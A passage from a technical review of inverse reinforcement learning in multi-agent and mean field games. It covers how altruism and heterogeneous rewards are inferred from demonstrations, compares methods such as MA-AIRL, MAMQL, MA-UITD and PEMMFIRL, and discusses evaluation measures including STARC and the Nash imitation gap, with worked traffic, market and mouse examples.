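This test is better evidence about the cooks' own rewards than about their altruism. PORP's altruism error with three pairs was 0.008, on a scale where 1 again means random guessing. If guesses ranged from −5 to 5, the estimates were off by about 0.26, as much as the whole range of the cooks' true altruism levels. Assuming every cook was selfish would have given a lower error, about 0.0025. The AI partners didn't depend directly on these estimates, because Villin and Dimitrakakis chose λ_AI themselves.

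### Partners who misread each other

The largest groups in these experiments had four players, and all the demonstrators were simulated. The learner also had to be given the transition function. The kitchen had 3,420 states, the largest version that fitted in the graphics processor's memory, so the method can't yet handle groups of hundreds.

The model also assumes that agents know each other's rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who know each other well. Agents who were still getting to know each other would change their behaviour as they learned. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) argue in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that people usually see what happens to others but not how rewarding it is for them. Their simulated agents instead judge a partner's situation by the reward they themselves would have received in the partner's place. These agents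 learned to cooperate in three games where selfish behaviour hurts the group.

An agent like this could mislead an observer who uses Villin and Dimitrakakis' model. Suppose Ana cares about her flatmates with λ = 0.5 and gains nothing herself. Ben values a clean kitchen at 2, and Ana wrongly believes that Cem does too. She washes up on 73 per cent of evenings with each of them. An observer who knows that Cem doesn't care about the kitchen would conclude that Ana is selfish and likes washing up.

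The model also gives each agent one altruism level for all partners. This rules out inequity aversion, another preference that Mohamed and colleagues study. An inequity-averse agent dislikes earning either more or less than others, so it wants to help partners who are behind it and hold back partners who are ahead. An observer would infer a positive altruism level from its behavior toward a poorer partner and a negative one from its behavior toward a richer partner.

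Another option is to specify in advance what agents want and estimate only how much they care about others. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) does this for drivers in recorded highway traffic. A driver's reward is cos φ times a selfish part plus sin φ times a social part, so tan φ plays the role of λ. The selfish part might penalise sudden acceleration, while the social part rewards safe distances and considerate lane changes. The method infers φ from a few moments of driving, assuming φ stays constant over a short interaction.

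Zhou and colleagues found that these estimates improved predictions of where cars would go, but that doesn't show that the estimates measure concern for others. The model counts keeping a safe distance as social, so a driver who stays far from other cars to protect their own would look considerate.

### Altruism in a crowd

Villin and Dimitrakakis' altruism level can't be used unchanged in a large population. In the two-road game, a driver who joins the first road when 60 per cent of drivers are on it adds a total of 0.6 to the other drivers' delays, which is an average of 0.0006 each if there are 1,001 drivers. A driver with λ = 1 would weigh this average against a personal delay of 0.6 and behave almost exactly like a selfish driver. A driver would need λ = 1,000 to act for the good of everyone.

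For a crowd, it makes more sense to fix the weight w = λ/(n − 1) that an agent puts on each other person. A driver then counts w times the total delay caused to others. If θ is again how much drivers mind congestion, they are indifferent between the roads when

θx + wθx = 0.6

With θ = 1, 60 per cent of traffic takes the first road if drivers are selfish (w = 0), and 30 per cent, the social optimum, if they care about everyone equally (w = 1).

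Mixed-individual mean field games cover the same range from selfishness to full cooperation in a different way. Carmona and colleagues present the idea in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (2023), where they interpolate between a mean field game and a planner's problem. Dayanıklı and Laurière use it in *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (2024) to explain why people often avoid exhausting a shared resource. Their follow-up, *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025), extends it to more general games, including one about fishers who share a stock of fish.

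In these games, an agent treats a share λ of the crowd as fixed and the rest as if it moved with the agent's own behaviour. This λ therefore runs in the opposite direction to Villin and Dimitrakakis' λ. Agents with λ = 1 play the ordinary selfish game, agents with λ = 0 reach the social optimum, and the altruism level is 1 − λ. Carmona and colleagues reverse this scale. In the two-road game, 1 − λ has exactly the same effect as w.

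A fisher may limit their catch out of concern for the others. A selfish fisher who believes that some of the others will copy them would limit their catch by the same amount. Concern for others and this belief produce identical equations, so no data on behaviour within the model could distinguish them.

### Learning a crowd's altruism level

In the shared-resource game of Cao and colleagues, an agent chooses actions α to minimise the expected value of

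½ ∫ [c_α α² + cₓ X² + c_μ (λm̄ + (1 − λ)x̄)²] dt

where m̄ is the crowd's average state and x̄ is the average state that the agent's own strategy would produce. All agents have the same costs and the same λ. The regulator, who sets cₓ and c_μ, wants to learn λ, with or without knowing the labour cost c_α.

Altruism affects only b(t), the part of an agent's action k(t)X + b(t) that doesn't depend on its own state:

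b(t) = −(B c_μ (1 − λ)/c_α) ∫ₜᵀ x̄(s) G(t, s) ds

Here B is how strongly actions move the state, and G(t, s) is how much of a push at time t remains at time s. The regulator gets c_α from k(t) and then solves this equation for λ. (The theorem prints the integral as starting at 0, but the algorithm correctly starts it at t.)

Cao and colleagues prove that this determines λ uniquely under the following conditions:

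- The strategy is linear in the agent's own state.
- k(t) follows the curve that the model predicts.
- b(t) is consistent with one altruism level that isn't negative, so the theorem excludes spite.
- The integral isn't zero. If the crowd's average state were always zero, altruism would have no effect on behaviour.
- If the regulator doesn't know the labour cost, the two parameters of the state's movement must be positive.

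The regulator needs to observe only one population because it knows the form of the costs and has set c_μ itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis let each agent's own reward be any function of state and action, so they need to observe each agent in two groups.

Cao and colleagues set the true altruism level in their simulation at 0.1, repeated the simulation up to 50 times and averaged the results. The estimates were close to the true level and became more precise with more repetitions. They were only slightly more variable when the labour cost was unknown.

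With real people, small departures from the model could distort this estimate. Halfway through the game, an altruism level of 0.1 changes the average action by only about 0.02, out of a total of about 0.26. If a habit unrelated to altruism shifted everyone's actions by another 0.02, the regulator would infer an altruism level of about 0.2 or about zero, depending on the direction of the shift.

### What counts as a different group for a crowd?

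Members of a large population are unlikely to notice if one of them is replaced. But to tell self-interest apart from concern for others, an observer can look for changes in what other people stand to lose.

Suppose 40 per cent of drivers take the first road and the observer doesn't know how much they mind congestion. That share implies θ(1 + w) = 1.5, which fits both selfish drivers who mind congestion a lot and altruistic drivers who mind it less. Changing the reward of the second road doesn't help the observer tell them apart, because the share on the first road still depends on the product θ(1 + w).

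Now suppose a company sends driverless delivery carts down the first road, adding as much traffic as 20 per cent of the drivers would. The carts delay drivers, but nobody minds delaying a cart. Drivers are then indifferent between the roads when θ(x + 0.2) + wθx = 0.6, and the explanations predict different shares:

| θ | w | Share of drivers on the first road without carts | With carts |
|---|---|---|---|
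| 1.5 | 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 40% | 30% |

The carts change the relation between what the driver loses by a choice and what everyone else loses by it. They do this for the crowd, as Cem did for Ana.

A regulator can create a similar contrast with a charge that depends only on the crowd's average behaviour. In Cao and colleagues' game, selfish agents ignore such a charge, so any response to it is evidence of altruism, or of a belief that others will follow. Suppose the shared resource also suffers an unknown natural harm h of the same form as the charge c_μ. The regulator can then infer (h + c_μ)(1 − λ) from the agents' behaviour, where 1 − λ is the altruism level. If this product is 0.3 when the charge is 1 and 0.4 when the charge is 2, the altruism level is 0.1 and h is 2. With a single charge, the regulator could not separate the altruism level from h.

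All these calculations assume that everyone is equally altruistic. Cao and colleagues leave populations with different altruism levels to future work, although Dayanıklı and Laurière already describe one such population in the mixed-population game. A share p of its agents is selfish, and the rest cooperate to minimise the average cost of their own group.

Totals alone can't always distinguish a mix of selfish and cooperative drivers from a population in which everyone is partly altruistic. In the two-road game with θ = 1, 40 per cent of drivers take the first road if everyone has w = 0.5, but also if 20 per cent are selfish and 80 per cent cooperate. If 60 per cent or more are selfish, the first road carries 60 per cent of the traffic, just as it would if nobody cooperated, because selfish drivers fill the space the others leave.

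Recordings of the same drivers over many days could distinguish the first two cases. If everyone is partly altruistic and follows the same policy, each driver takes the first road on about 40 per cent of days. In the mixed population, the selfish drivers take it every day and the cooperative ones on about a quarter of days.

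## How are separate rewards learned when agents want different things?

An observer who follows the same drivers from day to day can tell selfish drivers from cooperative ones only by keeping each driver's recordings separate. Mean field methods usually pool recordings from all agents. For example, MFIRL, MF-AIRL and the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* all infer one reward function from all the recorded paths.

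Pooling demonstrations can lead to badly wrong predictions when agents' preferences differ. Suppose that in the two-road game 60 per cent of drivers hardly mind congestion (θ = 0.5) and 40 per cent mind it a lot (θ = 2). The second road gives −0.6, as before. The tolerant drivers all take the first road, since even a full one would give them −0.5. The sensitive drivers would join them only if the first road had less than 30 per cent of the traffic, so they stay on the second. A learner that fits one shared reward to this 60–40 split infers θ = 1, which matches neither group. If the second road's reward then falls to −0.8, this learner predicts that the first road's share will rise to 80 per cent, but it stays at 60 per cent.

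### One discriminator per agent

Methods for small groups learn a separate reward for each agent. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced an early one, MA-AIRL. Each agent i has its own policy πᵢ and discriminator, and each pair trains as in MF-AIRL, which later adapted the same single-agent method to large populations. Agent i's discriminator contains a function fᵢ, the sum of a reward and a shaping term.

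MA-AIRL also needs an equilibrium concept that assigns a probability to every joint action. It uses the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which is the distribution of joint actions that an imaginary process settles into, wherever it starts. In this process, the agents take turns revising their actions. Each one sees the others' current actions and picks its own with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where α is the temperature. In longer games, the total expected reward replaces rᵢ.

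In the earlier game, two players each get 1 if they both choose left or both choose right. At a temperature of ⅓, this game has three quantal response equilibria, but the turn-taking process has only one long-run distribution. The players are both on the left 48 per cent of the time, both on the right 48 per cent, and mismatched otherwise.

The turn-taking assumption behind this uniqueness can make the learner infer the wrong rewards, because players who move at the same time can't see each other's choices. If they are in the quantal response equilibrium where each plays left 93 per cent of the time, they match in 87 per cent of rounds, and a learner that assumes turn-taking infers a reward for matching of 0.63 instead of 1. If they are in the equilibrium where both choose at random, it infers zero.

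MA-AIRL's theory fits the rewards using a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's action probability given all the others' actions. In the algorithm, however, each agent's policy depends only on the state. If training succeeds, fᵢ equals log πᵢ(aᵢ | s), as in MF-AIRL, so it doesn't depend on the others' current actions. In a single round of the stag hunt, MA-AIRL could learn how often a hunter hunts stag, but not that doing so is rewarded only if the other hunter does the same. It can learn such interactions only when the state reflects them, for example through the agents' positions.

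The original tests of MA-AIRL used two or three agents and 200 recordings of 50 steps each. In a game where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the learned policies scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the demonstrators and −391 for random play. In a competitive game, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.72 for one side and 0.67 for the other. MA-AIRL did not require users to specify which games were cooperative, but it did require a simulator to run each new set of policies.

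### Averaging over the others

MAMQL, from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, has no discriminators. For each agent, it learns the value of an action averaged over what the others are likely to do:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)], with the others' actions a₋ᵢ drawn from their policies

The agent's policy follows from Q̄ᵢ by the quantal response formula. With the others' policies held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and MAMQL adapts an existing single-agent method to solve it. It then obtains the average reward for each action by subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

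R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)]

Finally, it trains a network for the full reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) so that its average over the others' actions matches R̄ᵢ.

The last step can't fully recover an agent's reward, because the agent's behaviour reveals only averages over the others' actions. In one of MAMQL's tests, four cars cross a junction and each can slow down, hold its speed or speed up. In every state, each car's reward has 81 values, one for each combination of the four cars' actions, but the car's behaviour constrains only three averages. The network's design and regularisation determine the rest.

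An exact average over next states would also require |A|ⁿ⁻¹ transitions for each action, where |A| is the number of actions per agent. That is 27 for the four cars, but about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 agents with two actions each. MAMQL avoids this by using only the next state in the recording, which biases the estimate until the learned policies resemble the demonstrators'.

At the junction, MAMQL's policies earned a total reward of 1.71 per episode, compared with 1.72 for the demonstrators and 0.31 for the best baseline. In a two-player cooking game, MAMQL earned 13.2, compared with 24.3 for the demonstrators and 8.5 for the best baseline. MA-AIRL did very poorly in both games.

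The ranking doesn't hold in every game. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in Simple Spread, where two agents have to cover two landmarks. MA-AIRL's learned rewards had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ones, compared with −0.14 for MAMQL's. Each paper tested only two or three games, so it is hard to say which method is better in general.

### Shared features, separate preferences

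MA-AIRL and MAMQL run new policies in the environment during training. This is impossible with animals, because nobody can simulate their behaviour faithfully. Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD to learn from a fixed set of recordings instead, with either discrete or continuous actions.

MA-UITD assumes that rewards depend on the state that an agent arrives in. The agents share a list of features Φ, which a neural network learns, and each agent has its own preference vector wᵢ:

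rᵢ(s′) = Φ(s′) · wᵢ

The method then predicts how much of each feature an agent will encounter after taking an action. These predictions are called successor features:

Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, and the expectation averages over what agent i believes the others will do. The value of an action is Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ) · wᵢ, and the agent chooses actions by the quantal response formula.

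Suppose the two features are being at a feeding site and being near a partner. Heading for the site gives successor features of (5, 1), and following the partner gives (2, 6). A mouse with preferences (1, 0.1) values these options at 5.1 and 2.6, so it heads for the site. A mouse with preferences (0.2, 1) values them at 2 and 6.4, so it follows.

Two losses train the networks and preferences. The contrastive loss compares the action an agent took with K alternatives:

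−log [ exp(Q⁺/α) / (exp(Q⁺/α) + Σₖ exp(Qₖ⁻/α)) ]

Q⁺ is the value of the recorded action and Qₖ⁻ is the value of alternative k. This avoids having to add up exp(Q/α) over a continuous range of actions. The second loss makes the successor features consistent from one step to the next:

‖Ψᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γΨᵢ(sₜ₊₁, aᵢ,ₜ₊₁)‖²

Each recorded step contains a sample of what the other agents did and what happened next, so the method needs neither a simulator nor a separate model of those agents. It assumes that each agent's beliefs about the others match how the others actually behave. If a mouse misjudged its partner, MA-UITD would attribute the resulting behaviour to the mouse's preferences.

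The contrastive loss can also hide preferences that an agent shows in every state. For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues draw the alternatives from the agent's own actions elsewhere in the recordings. The score that minimises the loss then measures how much more common an action is in the current state than overall. If an animal moves slowly 90 per cent of the time in every state, slow and fast movements get the same score. The standard correction adds the log of the alternatives' probability density to each score when computing the policy, but the published formula doesn't include it.

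This may have contributed to the weaker results with continuous actions. In Simple Spread, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.94 with discrete actions and 0.83 with continuous ones. In Simple Push, where one agent tries to keep another away from a target, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.72 for the agent seeking the target and from 0.56 to 0.34 for its adversary. All these games had two agents.

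### Leaders and followers

Zhang and colleagues then applied MA-UITD to pairs of mice that received a reward only if both went to the same zone of an arena. Over training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. The researchers assumed that a mouse's reward was the sum of three parts, which depended on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

The leaders' learned rewards depended mainly on their own position. The followers' rewards depended more on distance from their partner and rose steeply when the partner was close. Across five pairs, followers valued closeness more than leaders did (P = 0.026 in a paired t-test at one short distance). Five pairs are so few that a sign test, which ignores the size of the differences, can't give a P value below 0.0625 even if all of them agree.

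The three-part reward also can't exactly represent the task, which rewarded the mice for being in the same zone together. To approximate the task's reward, the model has to assign some value to closeness, so a mouse that cared only about that reward could appear to enjoy company. This doesn't by itself explain why followers differed from leaders, but a follower may stay close because its partner is good at finding the right zone.

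Zhang and colleagues claim only that their learned rewards are compatible with the behaviour, not that they are the true rewards. They cite Freihaut and Ramponi's proof that demonstrations don't uniquely identify rewards in general games. They require the learned reward to make recorded actions more likely than the alternatives.

Restricting rewards to the arrival state rules out most potential-based shaping, because shaping also depends on the state that the agent leaves. But if a leader ignores the mouse following it, that mouse's choices can't show where it would like the leader to be, because they don't affect where the leader goes. Any map of that preference that the model learns then comes from the network rather than the mouse's behavior.

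Zhang and colleagues did not try to predict what the mice do with new partners or in a rearranged arena, which would be a useful check. They leave larger groups to future work.

### What more agents cost

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 5 to 20 agents on three tasks: gathering in one place, chasing a faster prey and lining up in the same direction. With a fixed number of demonstrations, MA-AIRL and a related imitation method performed worse as the group grew.

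The remedy uses the symmetry of these tasks. If a group gathers successfully, a rotated or mirrored recording shows an equally good gathering. Four rotations and four reflections turn each recording into eight. The discriminators also train on the transformed recordings, so that they score a situation the same way however it is rotated or mirrored.

The symmetric versions learned better policies from the same data. With ten agents, Tian and colleagues used 100 to 700 demonstrations for gathering and lining up, and 500 to 2,000 for the chase, which has a larger state space. Real robots using the symmetric version of MA-AIRL covered 13 per cent less distance when gathering and 17 per cent less in the chase than those using the ordinary version.

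However, symmetric MA-AIRL still did worse with a larger group in the lining-up task, scoring 286 with 10 agents but only 255 with 20. An eightfold increase in data also doesn't go far as agents are added. If each agent has five actions and the reward can depend on the joint action in any way, each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five, so eight times the data makes up for only one extra agent.

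This work barely addresses agents who want different things. The agents cooperated in all three tasks, and the theory applies the population-level assumption to a small group, treating the group's joint policy as optimal under a single reward. The symmetry can also fail when agents' preferences differ. If a mouse prefers the north corner of the arena, a rotated recording would wrongly show it preferring the east corner, unless the state includes the corner's position and the rotation moves it too.

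### A few types in one crowd

Another option for a large population is the multi-population mean field game, which has K types of agent. The reward for type k is rₖ(s, a, μ¹, …, μᴷ), so couriers, for example, can respond differently to other couriers than to learner drivers. In equilibrium, each type's policy is a best response to the flows of all the types.

If the learner knows each agent's type, MFIRL's objective applies directly. The learner estimates the flow of every type, holds all the flows fixed and fits one reward per type. In the example at the start of this section, drivers who always take the first road must have θ of at most 1, and drivers who never take it must have θ of at least 1. Both ranges are correct, whereas the pooled estimate was wrong for everyone. If the drivers made noisy choices at a known temperature, the learner could infer exact values of θ.

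Dividing agents into types makes it harder to learn how the reward depends on the crowd. With ten states, a single mean field has nine dimensions, but the mean fields of three types have 27 in total, and a recording still shows only one path through that space. Small types are also harder to measure. If a type has 25 members, the standard error of the share of them on a given road is about 10 percentage points.

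The uniqueness results of Ren and colleagues for several interacting populations don't help here because they require data on agents' expected future costs for every small starting density of every population, which no set of traffic recordings contains.

The observer may also not know anyone's type. Suppose that half the drivers value the first road one unit more than the second, and the other half value the roads equally. At a temperature of 1, drivers who prefer the first road take it on 73 per cent of days, and the others take it on 50 per cent. The observer then needs about 27 days of recordings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 about one driver's type. Types with more similar tastes would take much longer to tell apart.

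### A context for each population

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents PEMMFIRL, a method for learning from populations with different, unlabelled objectives. It extends MF-AIRL with a hidden context m that can take a few values. The reward becomes r(s, a, μ, m), and an inference model q(m | τ) estimates the context from a single path τ.

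The method estimates a separate mean field for each context, weighting every path by the probability that it belongs there:

μ̂ₜ(s | m) = Σⱼ q(m | τⱼ) 1[sₜʲ = s] / Σⱼ q(m | τⱼ)

Here 1[sₜʲ = s] is 1 if path j is in state s at time t and 0 otherwise. (The published formula leaves out the division by the context's overall share. With two equally common contexts, each estimated mean field would then add up to one half.)

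Without a further constraint, the learned reward could simply ignore m. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between the context and the simulated paths, which measures how much a path reveals about its context. The method minimises

E[D_KL(pᴱ(τ | m) ‖ p(τ | m))] − E[log q(m | τ)]

where pᴱ is the distribution of the demonstrators' paths and p is the distribution implied by the learned reward. The first part makes the two distributions match. The second rewards the learner when the inference model can guess the context from simulated paths.

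The second part can exaggerate differences. For example, if two equally common groups take the first road 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and each path contains a single choice, the objective is lowest when the model predicts 82 and 18 per cent. This is because more extreme behaviour makes the context easier to guess. The distortion shrinks as paths get longer, since a long path reveals its context anyway.

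A more serious limit is that the context, m, varies between populations, not between agents in the same population. Each value of m defines a separate mean field game in which all agents have the same reward and respond only to others with the same context. Chen and colleagues motivate the method with taxi drivers who have different preferences, but in their model, drivers with different preferences never interact.

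In the two-road example, if PEMMFIRL separated the tolerant drivers from the sensitive ones, it would leave out the tolerant drivers' traffic and model the sensitive drivers as if the first road were empty. An empty first road gives a reward of 0 and the second road gives −0.6, so no value of θ could explain why the sensitive drivers avoid the first road.

The simulated tests used VIRUS, MALWARE and INVEST, each with two equally likely contexts and paths of 50 steps. In INVEST, the cost of investing was either 0.2 or 0.5. PEMMFIRL's policies were closer to the demonstrators' than those of MF-AIRL and population-level IRL, neither of which can distinguish contexts. A comparison with MF-AIRL trained separately on each context would have shown how much inferring the context labels worsens PEMMFIRL's policies. The VIRUS results are also hard to interpret because the context changes only the distancing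 penalty, which the published formula again misplaces, so the two contexts would be identical.

In the last test, Chen and colleagues divided part of Queens, New York, into a 10 × 10 grid, used a month of taxi records from the area, and assumed two contexts. Depending on the maximum price, the learned policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3 to 3.4 per cent, while the number of passengers served fell by 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. But they calculated these profits with a function that depends on the learned contexts, and a policy designed for that function should do well on it whether or not the function describes what drivers want.

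### Building each reward from shared parts

Types force everyone in a group to have the same reward. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let every agent differ but build all the rewards from k shared components. Agent i's reward is roughly

rᵢ(s, a) = Wᵢ₁b₁(s, a) + … + Wᵢₖbₖ(s, a)

where the components b are common to everyone and the weights W are personal. The method first fits all the agents' policies with k shared functions and then converts each function into a reward component.

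This reduces the number of unknowns. With 1,000 drivers, 100 states and 5 actions, for example, separate policies have 400,000 free values. Using four shared functions reduces that to 5,600, and each new driver adds only four.

A driver also doesn't have to visit every state, because other drivers can supply the missing information, but the drivers who do visit a given state must have varied enough tastes. If everyone who uses a certain bridge feels the same about tolls, we can't learn from their recordings how a driver who feels differently would behave there. Tran and colleagues confirmed this by deleting selected observations. Errors grew in the direction of taste that those observations had covered, and grew less when they deleted the same number of observations at random with respect to taste.

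In three simulated tasks with 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, the learned rewards had correlations of 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78 with the true ones in states that the agent itself had not visited. Learning each agent's rewards separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18, and dividing the agents into four clusters gave 0.88, 0.24 and 0.35. Going from 8 to 128 agents increased the running time by a factor of only about 1.8.

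The method removes the ambiguity caused by reward shaping by assuming that, in every state, a known weighted average of the rewards for the different actions is the same for all agents. This assumption is similar to the economists' convention of setting the reward for staying closed to zero, and it can be wrong for the same reasons. More importantly, each agent in these tests faced its own decision problem, and its choices didn't affect the other agents.

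### Between one reward and a thousand

Whether to learn separate rewards depends on how much people differ and how much data each person supplies. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads at a temperature of 1, and the extra value they put on the first road has a standard deviation of 0.3 across drivers. If the roads are about equally popular, n days of recordings give an estimate of one driver's extra value with a standard error of about 2/√n.

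With ten days of data per driver, a separate estimate of each driver's reward has an error of 0.63. Using the population average for everyone is more accurate for a typical driver, with an error of 0.3. Separate estimates become more accurate than the average after about 44 days. A weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either, with an error of 0.27 after ten days. If the observer could sort the drivers into four equal types that halved the spread, the error would be about 0.16.

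These figures concern a single number per driver. A reward with hundreds of values needs far more data, which strengthens the case for sharing parts of it. The existing methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What differs between agents | Largest test | Agents with different rewards interact | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | Whole reward | 20 agents, all cooperative | Yes | Yes |
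| MAMQL | Whole reward | 4 agents | Yes | Yes |
| MA-UITD | Weights on shared features | 2 agents | Yes | No |
| PEMMFIRL | Context of the whole population | Mean field | No | Yes |
| Shared components | Weights on shared components | 128 agents | No | No |

None of these tests involves hundreds of agents who both interact and have different rewards. Several designs could handle this case, but they seem not to have been tested at that scale in published work. One design is the multi-population version of MFIRL described above, with the types inferred from the recordings. Unlike PEMMFIRL, it would have to combine the types into one crowd that everyone responds to.

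Another approach is to treat the recorded crowd as fixed and apply shared components. Then 1,000 drivers face 1,000 separate decision problems on the same roads, which is close to the setting Tran and colleagues studied. MA-UITD could be adapted similarly by replacing the other agents' individual positions with the mean field.

Holding the crowd fixed helps only with learning the rewards. Predicting what happens when a road closes requires computing a new equilibrium for the whole mix of tastes, including those of unrecorded drivers. If the recordings came from a navigation app whose users dislike congestion more than most people do, the predicted traffic could be wrong even if each user's learned reward were accurate.

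## What test would show that learned rewards reproduce both cooperation and competition?

Suppose the traders in a town decide each week whether to take a stall at the market or sell from home. More stalls attract more customers but also add competition. If a share x of the traders go to the market, each of them earns 11x − 10x², and those at home earn 2.4. An extra stall raises the other stalls' earnings if fewer than 55 per cent of traders are at the market, and lowers them if more are.

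The game has two stable equilibria. In one, 80 per cent of traders go to the market. In the other, nobody goes, because a single stall would attract no customers. A third equilibrium, at 30 per cent, is unstable, because a few stalls more or fewer would tip the market towards one of the other two. The social optimum is for 60 per cent to go, which gives an average reward of 2.76, compared with 2.4 in all three equilibria.

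Suppose a learner sees 80 per cent go every week and infers that a stall is worth 6.4 − 5x. This inferred reward has the same value and slope as the true reward at 80 per cent. But it omits the cooperative part of the game, because an extra stall now always hurts the others. Most of the measures in use would not detect this error.

### Matching the recorded behaviour

Many experiments measure how far the learned behaviour is from the demonstrations. The traffic example in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* uses the policy error, and Chen and colleagues also measure the difference between mean field flows. In the market, both rewards can keep 80 per cent of traders at their stalls, so both errors are zero.

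Matching the flow alone proves little, even about behaviour. *Matching Multiple Experts* describes a game with three states and two players who always receive the same reward. Both demonstrators always choose the first action and earn an average of 2/3 per step. If the second player always chooses the other action instead, the pair visits each state just as often but loses 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second player could gain about 167 in total discounted reward by switching back to the first action.

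If the actions also match, and the demonstrators visit every state, the learned policy is the demonstrators' equilibrium. This guarantee fails if the demonstrators never visit some states, because a player who deviates may reach one, and the recordings don't show how the others would respond there.

Even a perfect match to the demonstrations is weak evidence about the reward. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* that a learner who holds the recorded population fixed doesn't need a reward that depends on the population. The learner can imitate the demonstrators with a reward that varies over time instead, but that reward can't describe cooperation or competition.

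### Gems and average returns

Another common measure is the learned policy's return under the true reward. It shows whether the policy's mistakes reduce that return, but it may not show whether the policy has lost cooperative or competitive behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested MA-UITD, MAMQL and MA-AIRL in a game called Gems, where two players move around for up to 80 steps. Each player can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. (Each player seems to get the full 6, since the demonstrators' average return is above 3.) Half the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive. An appendix counts the two kinds of gem:

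| | Average return per player | Purple gems, as a share of gems collected | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 3.581 | 50% | – |
| MA-UITD | 2.953 | 44.8% | 0.71 |
| MAMQL | 2.587 | 50.9% | 0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.516 | 0% | 0.23 |

MA-AIRL learned only to compete. This problem shows up in its return because purple gems are worth much more than private ones. But a policy that never competes could go unnoticed if it were judged by return alone. Two players who never took a private gem but collected the purple one in 60 per cent of episodes would average 3.6 and appear to match the demonstrators.

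MAMQL's average mix was closer to the true mix than MA-UITD's, but its three training runs varied a lot. A typical MAMQL run was about 9 percentage points off, compared with about 5 for MA-UITD. MAMQL's return is also too low for the number of purple gems in its mix, so some of its episodes probably ended without any gem.

In a version of Gems with continuous actions, MA-UITD earned a return of 3.983, compared with 3.337 for the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues describe this as matching expert performance, but the higher return means that the learned players reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour less accurately. Since a player gets at most 1 without the purple gem, the learned players must have cooperated in at least 60 per cent of episodes.

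The researchers built the dataset with an even split between cooperation and competition, so a correct reward doesn't have to reproduce that split. Heading for the purple gem pays off only if the other player does the same, so cooperation and competition are probably both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. A better test of the learned reward is whether both kinds of play are equilibria under it.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

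In a simulation, researchers can compare the learned reward directly with the true one. The table gives the correlations between the two for steps in recordings that the learner was not trained on.

A learned reward can also correlate highly with the true reward without reproducing competition. The 500 test episodes of Gems contained 10,274 steps, almost all with a reward of zero. If a player shared a purple gem in half the episodes and took a private one in a quarter, a learned reward of 6 for purple gems and zero for private ones would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, even though it would give players no reason to compete.

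Ordinary distances between rewards have other problems. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by 100 greatly changes its values but leaves every preference between policies the same. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Potential-based shaping can also make equivalent rewards look different.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both scale and shaping. STARC is a family of such distances. One version works as follows:

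1. Pick any policy π and calculate its value V in each state under the reward R.
2. Replace R(s, a) by R(s, a) − V(s) + γE[V(s′)], which removes the effect of shaping.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes the effect of scale.
4. Do the same for the other reward and measure the distance between the results.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is true. A small distance therefore guarantees that this loss is small, at least for one agent in one environment. Calculating V can take a lot of computation, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) focuses on distances that don't require it, such as EPIC.

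Two rewards with a STARC distance of zero in one environment can predict different behavior in another. In the earlier traffic example, the reward log π and the linear reward have a STARC distance of zero in the original environment because they rank all policies the same way there, but their traffic predictions differed greatly after an improvement to the main road. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities and would give a nonzero distance between them. Someone using STARC should recalculate the distance for each environment of interest.

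We could apply STARC to a mean field game by holding the crowd fixed, so that each agent faces a single-agent problem. But the true market reward and 6.4 − 5x are identical at the recorded crowd, so we would also have to calculate the distance at many other crowds. STARC also ignores a constant added to every reward, and a harm that depends only on the crowd, such as the average-quality term in INVEST, is constant once the crowd is fixed. Two rewards can therefore have zero distance at every possible crowd and still have different social optima.

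When agents have different rewards, rescaling each one separately also hides any error in their relative sizes, which affect the societal reward.

### The Nash imitation gap

Ramponi and colleagues introduced the Nash imitation gap because matching a policy doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Let μ^π be the flow that results when everyone follows the learned policy π. The gap is

max_π′ J(μ^π, π′) − J(μ^π, π)

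where J is an agent's total expected reward under the true reward function. MFIRL's objective makes the same comparison, but for the demonstrators under the learned reward.

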